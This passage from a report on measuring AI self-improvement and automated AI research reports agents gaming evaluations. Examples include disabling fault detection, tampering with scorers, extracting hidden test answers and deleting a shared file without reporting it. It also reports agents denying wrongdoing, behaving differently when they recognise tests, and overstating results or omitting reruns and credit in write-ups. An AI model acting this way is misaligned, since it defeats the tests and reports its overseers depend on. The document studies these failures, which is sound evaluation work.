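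Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw something similar with the Darwin Gödel Machine. In a side experiment, they asked it to fix a fault that made agents claim to have used tools when they had not. One agent got a perfect score by disabling the fault detection instead of fixing the fault. In both cases, the system could change something that the evaluation depended on.

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the highest rate, at 62.8%. Gray Swan's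 definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

A rate of 0.8% shows that capable agents don't have to cheat often. However, that rate is an average over 25 human-designed scenarios. A self-improvement loop may run thousands of attempts and keep the ones that score highest, so it can find and preserve rare cheats. This doesn't always happen, and in the AIDE² experiments reward hacking became less common.

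Cheating can account for a large part of a score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at a set of cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but they solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed what was forbidden and warned of automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four cases instructions against cheating led to more of it.

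Asking a system whether it cheated may not reveal that it did. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five took shortcuts that the rules prohibited. When the testers asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, as The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported. The institute used another model to look for cheating in the records of each run, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases.

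Models may also recognise when they are being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's tests, describes more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves at work. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops developers from training on them but doesn't stop a model from noticing that a situation looks artificial. A self-improvement loop could select for this, because a version that behaves well only during tests scores the same as one that always behaves well.

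Cheating can also spread through the records that agents share. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated even with no earlier work to look at. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat offered limited protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject one. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work.

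Vaid's agents worked in teams and did not rewrite themselves. But many self-improvement loops also let later versions read the logs and notes of earlier ones, so a similar effect seems likely. If so, developers should remove rejected cheats from the shared record instead of just marking them as failures.

### Evaluators that improve alongside the agent

A fixed evaluator gives the loop a fixed target to exploit and becomes less useful as the agents improve. In a blog post, Iacob and colleagues at the University of Cambridge and other institutions report that their long searches with a fixed evaluator stalled once all the strong candidates looked about the same. One response is to let the evaluator improve as well.

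The danger is criterion drift, in which scores rise because the test has become easier, not because the agents have improved. For example, if a loop that writes papers chose its AI reviewers by how many of those papers they accepted, it would select the most lenient reviewer.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, describe a system that limits this drift by testing each new evaluator against a fixed reference. They named it after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. The search for better agents follows the Huxley-Gödel Machine, with these additions:

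1. The run consists of periods called epochs. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades the work of every agent.
2. Meanwhile, the system also evolves new evaluators. It tests them on the anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of an epoch, a new evaluator takes over only if it does better on the anchor than the current one.
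4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It grades an older agent again only when the search returns to it.

The system compares evaluators by a cautious estimate of their accuracy, the 5th percentile of the plausible values given the results so far. An evaluator that gets 17 of 20 examples right has a raw accuracy of 85%, but its cautious estimate is only about 67%. One that gets 80 of 100 right has a cautious estimate of about 72%, so it would rank higher.

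Erasing the old scores was essential. In a control run that kept them, a new evaluator hardly changed the ranking of the agents. Regrading everything after each replacement takes a lot of computation, so the intervals between possible replacements double as the run goes on, which keeps total regrading proportional to the length of the run.

The anchor limits drift because being lenient toward the agents does not improve a new evaluator's accuracy on it. Human reviewers rejected half of the papers in the anchor, so an evaluator that accepted everything would be right only half of the time. Iacob and colleagues also prove that if every evaluator's measured accuracy is within *η* of its true accuracy on the anchor, the chosen evaluator is at most 2*η* less accurate than the one it replaces. With a measurement error of 3 points, a replacement could be at most 6 points less accurate.

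This guarantee concerns how accurately an evaluator grades the anchor. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that a fixed reference makes the evaluators comparable over time, but not the scores they give to outputs. An evaluator can be accurate on papers written by people and still misjudge papers written by AI. Iacob and colleagues evolved a reviewer without the new method, and it accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones.

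To correct this, they collected the AI-written papers that each displaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of AI-written papers and 32% of human ones, and agreed with 80% of the human decisions. Similar acceptance rates are an improvement on obvious favouritism, but they don't show that the reviewer judges AI papers correctly. Nobody had established which AI papers deserved acceptance, and the reward for rejecting them applied to good and bad papers alike.

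Iacob and colleagues compared the Red Queen Gödel Machine with hyperagents that used the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search and a fixed evaluator. The best agents scored as follows:

| Work | Measure | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (DeepSWE) | Held-out tasks passed | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Coding (Polyglot) | Held-out tasks passed | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Writing papers | Mean acceptance rate from four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
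| Writing proofs | Mean grade out of 7 from three AI graders | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The coding results are the easiest to trust because they rest on executable tests, but the differences are small. DeepSWE had only 28 held-out tasks, so scores of 82.1% and 75.0% mean 23 and 21 tasks solved. On Polyglot, the difference was three tasks out of 166. The clearer benefit there was that the new system used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Both benchmarks had tests available, and the evolving evaluator was an additional code reviewer that gave the search a second assessment using little compute.

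The gain in writing papers is by far the largest, and part of it remains when search budgets are similar. The writer with 40.5% acceptance used about five times the baseline's search tokens, but another writer reached 38.8% with about as many tokens as the baseline. The measurement is unreliable, however, because the four AI reviewers disagreed widely, accepting from 5% to 86% of the best writer's papers. One of them was the system's own evolved reviewer, though without it the best writer's acceptance rate would still be about 1.7 times the baseline's. More importantly, no person reviewed the papers. The writer may have improved, or it may have learned to produce papers that AI reviewers accept, as in Zhou's experiment. Without human judgements of the same papers, there is no way to estimate *λ*.

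In the proof results, which prover scored higher depended on whether the panel included the system's own evolved grader. With that grader, the evolved prover scored 4.33 and a human-designed prover scored 4.07. Without it, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08. The standard errors are about 0.4, so neither comparison is conclusive, but the shift is in the direction that shared bias would produce. The human-designed prover also earned full marks more often, on 55.0% of the gradings compared with 48.3%.

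The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, which announced the work in July 2026, before the DeepSWE results, described it as preliminary and said that longer searches would be needed to see how far the method can go. Longer searches would also use the anchor more often, because the system checks the same examples whenever it might replace an evaluator. Like any benchmark, these examples can become less reliable with repeated use, so Iacob and colleagues keep separate test examples.

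Iacob and colleagues also acknowledge that the anchor restricts the evaluator to what the reference can already measure. An evaluator that understood papers better than the human reviewers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them, even when it was right. They hope to use the anchor only as a safeguard and improve the evaluators through other objectives. Their first attempt at this, the reviewer that learned to reject AI-written papers, brought back the original difficulty because the new objective had no trusted answers of its own.

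## Why agents' research work is hard to score

A coding benchmark can score an attempt as soon as it ends, because someone wrote the tests in advance. To improve AI systems on their own, agents would also have to do research, which means choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding when an idea has failed. This work can take days, and usually nobody knows beforehand what a good result would look like. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that skills relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

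### How research differs from a benchmark task

Repeated runs of the same agent can differ widely. Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) note in *Inverse Rubric Optimization* that this variation is often largest in tasks that allow many different actions, which are also the tasks that produce the complex behaviour researchers want to study. More runs would average it out, but each one takes a lot of computing power. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, agents tried to make the training of a small language model more efficient, and a run lasted up to eight days on eight processors, or 1,536 processor-hours. The study divided 153 runs among 18 models, or eight or nine runs per model, whereas detecting a 2-point gain in a success rate can take thousands.

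A score also depends on the harness. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) gives an example from ARC, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles. The official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its older actions too. A harness that kept the reasoning and condensed the older material raised the model's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. Anyone comparing two models therefore has to decide whether to use the same harness for both, which may suit one better, or to give each its own.

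Research questions have many acceptable answers. Two good researchers can choose different data and methods, and reviewers often disagree about which work is good. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

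A grade for the finished work leaves out side effects. In one run that Kirgis and colleagues studied, the agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository. The paper it wrote would have earned the same grade whether or not it had done this. To find such problems, someone has to read the record of the run. Members of the same team report in Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they spent more than a hundred hours on the agents' logs.

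The benefits of research can also take a long time to appear. If AI is speeding up AI research, later models should improve faster, but METR (2026) notes that this evidence appears only once a model has the new capabilities. Even then, researchers have to estimate how much of the progress came from people and from more computing power. Reports of individual AI contributions arrive sooner, but they over-represent successes. A self-improving system has to keep or reject each change long before evidence from later models is available.

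Developers rely on small, quick experiments, whose results may not hold at full scale. Prime Intellect is not confident that the methods its agents found would scale up or be useful in real training. A gain can also disappear later. Anthropic had agents look for ways to correct undesirable behaviour in models, but did not test whether the corrections would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

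Five experiments show how these difficulties grow as people specify less of the work in advance.

### Speeding up a training program

The most tightly specified of the five is a test that Anthropic repeats for every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI model, and has to cut the running time as far as it can without failing any of the original correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 sped up the code by an average factor of about 3 in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview by a factor of about 52 in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a factor of 4.

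Grading is easy here because it only requires timing the code and running a set of checks. Comparisons between models are also fair, since they all start from the same code. But the figure of 52 is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose the starting code takes 100 seconds and an agent cuts that to 2, a 50-fold speed-up. If the developers had already cut the time to 10 seconds, the same final program would be only a 5-fold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the figure depends heavily on the starting code and does not represent a speed-up in real training. According to Prime Intellect, Anthropic's internal test of automated research runs on ordinary processors, whereas developers train large models on specialised ones.

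The comparison with people is also limited because it doesn't show how far a researcher could get in a week. A more practical use of a fixed task is to measure how much a model helps the person using it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to speed up a script that trains a model further. They were randomly given either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This result compares two models on one well-defined task, so it is only weak evidence of how much either would help someone decide what to work on.

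### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a fixed score to raise but let them invent the method. The agents had to find a way to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. This is a small-scale version of the problem people would face if they had to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

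The score has a floor, which is the weak model's performance, and a ceiling, which is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. It measures how much of the gap a method recovers:

share recovered = (method's performance − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would score 0.5.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best of these scored 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code. Their best method scored 0.97. The project used 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

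This is an impressive result, but the researchers tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents could try anything. The agents also had far more time. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total.

Besides supplying the problem and the scoring rule, people gave each agent a different broad direction to start from. In a comparison run without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score.

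The researchers hid the test answers from the agents, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time. The 0.97 is therefore a development score. Some agents trained many copies of a model from different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. Agents also worked out the hidden answers to particular examples by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks. Limiting submissions prevented them only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

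A better test is whether the methods work elsewhere. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on new sets of mathematics and programming problems, allowing changes only to the settings. The highest-scoring method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the strong model's own guesses, which were much worse there.

Moving to a larger scale was harder. The original experiments used models with about half a billion and 4 billion weights. Wen and colleagues then took a method that had scored 0.78 in those experiments and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they applied the method badly, because they tried only one simple way of getting the model to express a preference. The method may still work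 at that scale, but its original score was not enough to show that it would.

### RSI Bench

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a much broader test built by the company Scale AI. About 60 researchers contributed 45 tasks from ten areas of AI development, including choosing training data, designing models and building evaluators. An agent receives a working baseline, a script for checking its progress and up to 12 H100-hours. An H100-hour is one hour on an H100, a processor widely used to train AI models.

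When the time is up, a separate system tests the agent's submission. The agents never see this test or its scores while they work, so they can't extract answers from it as the weak-to-strong agents did. The final score is the share of the gap between the baseline and the best possible score that the agent has closed. For example, if the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the agent has closed 63 of the 89 points, or 71%. A version that is worse than the baseline gets a negative score.

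Yi and Gosai tested 13 models, with three attempts at each task. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, closing 29.7% of the gap on average. Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%, and GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, closed 24.9%. The agents made progress on infrastructure and on post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model particular skills and behaviour. They did worst on pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns from a very large dataset. No model averaged more than 6.2% on those tasks.

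The benchmark's developers take unusually thorough precautions against bad grading. Before adding a task, they have agents try to break its grader instead of solving the task, and they fix any weaknesses the agents find. The grader must mark a submission that changes nothing as invalid. The developers also rerun the baseline to see how much its score varies, and they use a model to check the record of every trial for signs of rule-breaking.

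Even so, closing 29.7% of the gap doesn't make an agent 30% as good as a researcher, because the scale ends at a theoretical limit that people may not be able to reach either. On some tasks the limit is a loss of zero, meaning no error in a model's predictions. A language model can't achieve that on ordinary text, because text is partly unpredictable. A team that reduced a model's loss from 3.0 to 2.8 might have made a valuable discovery, but it would have closed less than 7% of the gap. This may partly explain the low scores on pre-training, depending on how many of those tasks use loss. Reviewers also selected tasks that were still hard for the best models, which lowers the average.

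Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. Their conclusion rests on the hypothesis that it would at least require an agent to be good at tasks like these. This hypothesis is plausible, but even a high score wouldn't establish recursion without a swap test.

RSI Bench's tasks are also small. If all 1,755 attempts had used their full budgets, they would have taken 21,060 H100-hours in total. OpenRSI, a research community building a larger benchmark, plans one pre-training task that takes 18,432 H100-hours per run and one post-training task that takes 20,864, about as much as all the RSI Bench attempts together. Repeating runs of that size often enough to average out the noise would be very expensive.

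### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave agents one large problem instead of many small ones. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results. The agents had to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing method. Epoch compared the agents' results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

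GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each received 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide what to try next. Any technique that performed well enough counted, so they didn't have to guess the paper's method.

On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain but made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods at similar running times and counted only the legitimate part of Sol's work, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its result may understate what Anthropic's models could do.

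Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a high score by luck. Their records show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or already existed. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves.

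Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, so their task was closer to carrying out a known idea than to inventing one. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It never credited SDPO, although it had searched for the name in the code it was given. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments, then presented another change as its main contribution, although that change added little to the score. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

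Epoch set a high standard by comparing the agents with a published success, and many researchers who tried to beat the same baseline would presumably fail too. A single technique also can't show how agents would do on other research problems. But other evidence from Epoch suggests that the newest models have weaknesses outside research as well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

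### Questions without a fixed score

Kirgis and colleagues evaluated agents' research without a numerical target. They gave agents a central question from each of two unpublished papers and asked original authors to grade the results as conference submissions. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agents could not have memorised the answers or found them online, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

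One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can separate and control its personality traits. The other was how to detect, without knowing the correct answers, when new data has made a model like TabPFN less accurate. TabPFN makes predictions from tables of data.

The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The authors gave their papers these grades:

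| | Personality traits | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and produced complete papers. This was better than expected, since 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors. People stepped in to fix a fault in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

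The research was much weaker. The TabPFN agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none of them worked and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The other agent chose its five personality traits by hand and measured them mainly by counting words associated with each trait. Because it had also trained the model on text typical of those traits, the word counts could have exaggerated its success. David Africa, who graded this second paper, did find one result interesting: training a model to imitate the style of a misbehaving model did not make it misbehave more generally.

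The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa commented that the agent's work "basically misses the point of our paper", which he would have left out of a real review and an outside reviewer could not have said. But his main objections, to the choice of traits, the small datasets and the circular measure, would apply whatever approach he preferred.

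Two questions are a very small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their core team is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the failure. The agent again failed to make a new contribution, but it found a dataset with real changes to test its ideas on, while the first agent had relied mostly on artificial ones. The experiments did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better.

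### Bad judgement and difficult grading

A poor result can come from the agent's decisions or from a grader that fails to recognise good work. In Epoch's experiment and the shadow evaluations, the main problem was the agents' judgement, since the choice of grader made little difference to the overall verdict. Sol's method fell far short of SDPO whether Epoch credited it with 35% of the gain or 15%. Both rejected papers also failed the review that the agents themselves had arranged.

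The logs of the shadow evaluations show where the agents went wrong. The agent working on personality traits had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, when a quick test of its first idea gave some positive results. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It had more than four days left but never looked for another approach. Both agents finished with over half of their model budget unspent. Sol, by contrast, used up its $3,000 in just over two days, before it had properly tested its best candidate.

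The agents already had much of the feedback they needed, so better feedback might not have helped. A separate copy of the model reviewed each draft without seeing the rest of the work, and it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. For example, it criticized the hand-picked traits and the leap from a few failed tests to a general conclusion. But it listed serious problems alongside minor ones, and the agents treated both much the same. They usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims, when they needed new data or a different approach.

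Both agents also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated tool that recommended accepting some early drafts, even though their other reviewers were far more critical. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) similarly concludes that nobody should rely on this tool alone. It also finds that computing power does not limit automated research, which fits the unspent budgets.

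The same weaknesses appeared when Kirgis and colleagues tried to have a model improve the harness. After some pilot runs, they gave Claude Fable 5 the logs and asked it to prevent the failures they had seen. It made sweeping changes based on a single run and replaced one rule of thumb with another, without solving the underlying problems. In this one round of a self-improvement loop, the model misjudged what its evidence could support.

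RSI Bench supports the same conclusion. Its agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and looked for shortcuts. A well-built hidden test can detect the effects of these mistakes, but it can't prevent an agent from making them.

The weak-to-strong project had a different problem. Its agents were very good at raising the score, but it was unclear what the score meant for larger models. The hard task fell to the experimenters, who had to design a measurement that would predict success at full scale and could not be gamed. More capable agents make this harder because they find flaws in the measurement that its designers missed.

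Scoring an agent's judgement directly is also difficult. Anthropic tried this with 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude, all chosen because the researcher had taken an unproductive direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's decision. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

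Those percentages come only from cases where the researcher could have done better, so they are not win rates against researchers in general. Anthropic also tested 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of them, which shows that it did not simply favour other models. But nobody carried out the suggestions, so the judge had to compare the actual outcome of the researcher's decision with a prediction of where the model's would have led. The rise from 51% to 64% is some evidence that models are getting better at choosing a next step, as long as the judge's predictions are equally good for both models.

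It is also hard to know when to trust an automated reviewer of research. The reviewer in the shadow evaluations correctly rejected both papers, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done the same. It would have to be tested on good papers as well to show whether it can recognise good work. It was also too generous, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright.

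Conference acceptance would not be a reliable measure of an agent's research, because developers can easily generate many papers and report only the ones that are accepted. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance and the decisions are independent, a developer who submits 20 papers has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. Even a careful reviewer sees only the finished paper, which may not show how the agent chose its results.

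In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two systems that carry out a whole research project, from hypothesis to paper. They gave the systems an invented puzzle so that they couldn't rely on memory. Both systems tended to report the experiments that had done best on the test data, even when the same methods had done badly on the data meant for choosing between them. Both also sometimes created their own datasets, or used only part of the data provided, without disclosing this in their papers.

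Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for faults of this kind. It was right 51% of the time when it read only the finished papers, about the same as chance, and 74% of the time when it also read the logs and code.

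## How strong the feedback is, and how it is measured in a laboratory

AI agents can be poor at running their own research and still make human researchers much faster. That help may bring only a one-off gain, or it may make progress accelerate. That depends on whether better AI adds to research faster than new discoveries become harder to make.

### When progress accelerates

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. They apply it to algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which rises when developers find ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. Between 2019 and 2026, for example, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of about 700. Leaving out a constant, the model is

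growth rate of *A* = *R*<sup>*λ*</sup> / *A*<sup>*β*</sup>

Here *R* is research input, such as the work of human researchers. The exponent *λ* determines how much progress speeds up when research input rises, and *β* determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *λ* is 0.5, quadrupling the input doubles the growth rate. If *β* is 0.8, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 43% when research input stays constant.

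Now suppose that AI does the research, and that research input rises in proportion to *A*. The formula becomes

growth rate of *A* = *A*<sup>*λ* − *β*</sup>

Growth accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*, slows down if it is smaller, and stays at a constant percentage if the two are equal. With some illustrative values, and a first doubling that takes 12 months, successive doublings of efficiency take this many months:

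| Case | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *λ* = 0.8, *β* = 0.5 | 12 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.4 |
| *λ* = 0.5, *β* = 0.8 | 12 | 14.8 | 18.2 | 22.4 |
| *λ* = 0.5, *β* = 0.8, research input fixed | 12 | 20.9 | 36.4 | 63.3 |

AI makes a large difference even when *β* is greater than *λ*. The fourth doubling takes about 22 months with its help and 63 without. But each doubling still takes longer than the one before, so progress slows unless something else, such as hiring, adds to the research.

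In practice, AI companies hire more people and buy more processors every year. Suppose that this growth has kept efficiency tripling annually, with *λ* at 0.5 and *β* at 0.8. A new AI tool then quadruples research input once and never improves. The pace of progress doubles at first, but the company also uses up the easier ideas sooner. After a year the pace is only 1.26 times the old one, and after two years 1.09 times. The company ends up about nine months ahead of where it would have been, progressing at its old pace. The gain is one-off, but for the first year it would look a lot like the start of an acceleration.

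When *λ* is greater than *β*, the formula implies that doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period, which is a little over five years for the first row of the table. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that such growth is harder to achieve than economic models suggest, because the time needed to complete the loop once would have to fall rapidly towards zero. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite.

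### The limit set by experiments

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model, while 10% went into final training runs.

A simple way to include this limit is to set research input equal to the square root of the product of labour and computing power for experiments. If AI increases labour in proportion to *A* but computing power stays fixed, research input rises only with the square root of *A*. Growth then accelerates only if half of *λ* is greater than *β*. With *λ* at 0.8 and *β* at 0.5, the limit turns acceleration into a gradual slowdown, with successive doublings taking 12, 12.9, 13.8 and 14.8 months.

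The real limit may be stricter than the square-root formula, under which a hundred times more labour always produces ten times more research. If every idea needs an experiment of a certain size, extra labour stops helping once all the processors are busy. But better researchers might learn more from each experiment and waste fewer of them. Two of Cunningham's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to estimate how well labour can substitute for experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

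Progress can also stall because AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of computing power. If AI cuts one of them to a tenth, the total falls from 100 to 55. Another tenfold cut to the same process reduces the total only to 50.5. Some processes also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a processor's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI starts to help with whatever is holding it back.

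An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might get much better at the skills that improve algorithms, whose results are often easy to check, without becoming much more useful elsewhere. The loop would continue, but it might have little effect on the wider economy.

### How strong the loop is now

The feedback loop has three links. More research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models add to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues express each link as the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of these three numbers, so halving any one of them halves it. Progress accelerates without outside help if the product is greater than 1.

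In principle, we can estimate the return to research effort, which equals *λ*/*β* in the simple model, from historical data. During steady growth, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. But the data are poor. Recent estimates of efficiency growth for the whole development process range from a factor of 3.5 to a factor of 10 per year. If research effort triples each year, those figures imply a return between 1.1 and 2.1.

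In METR's note on the paper, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call the link from more capable models to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain. For their calibration, they measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. The loop would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, that compounds to a 2.4-fold rise, compared with the 4-fold rise needed to sustain the acceleration.

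By this estimate, AI is speeding up research but the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. The gap is fairly small, though, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. The note describes the calibration as a very loose first draft and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) was much more sceptical. He cited the same model but concluded that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He also thought that OpenAI's data pointed to a weak loop, and that nobody was yet seeing signs of acceleration. He wrote this in September, before METR published evidence of an acceleration at Anthropic.

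The 9% estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which come largely from the companies themselves. Any bias in those reports also biases the estimated strength of the loop.

### Counting code

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By the third quarter, the figure was more than 45 times, according to an October securities filing that Infobae reported on. Anthropic called the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

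Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic had not considered them worth four years of an engineer's time, so counting them as four years of output overstates their value.

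Writing code is also only part of a researcher's job. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research as a whole. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and the rest of the work can partly substitute for it, a standard economic formula gives

8<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 2.83

so the researcher becomes about 2.8 times as productive. All of Kwa's models gave a figure above 2. They assume that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If the same work now takes twice as many lines, the real increase in code is fourfold and the formula gives only 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

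### Asking the people who use it

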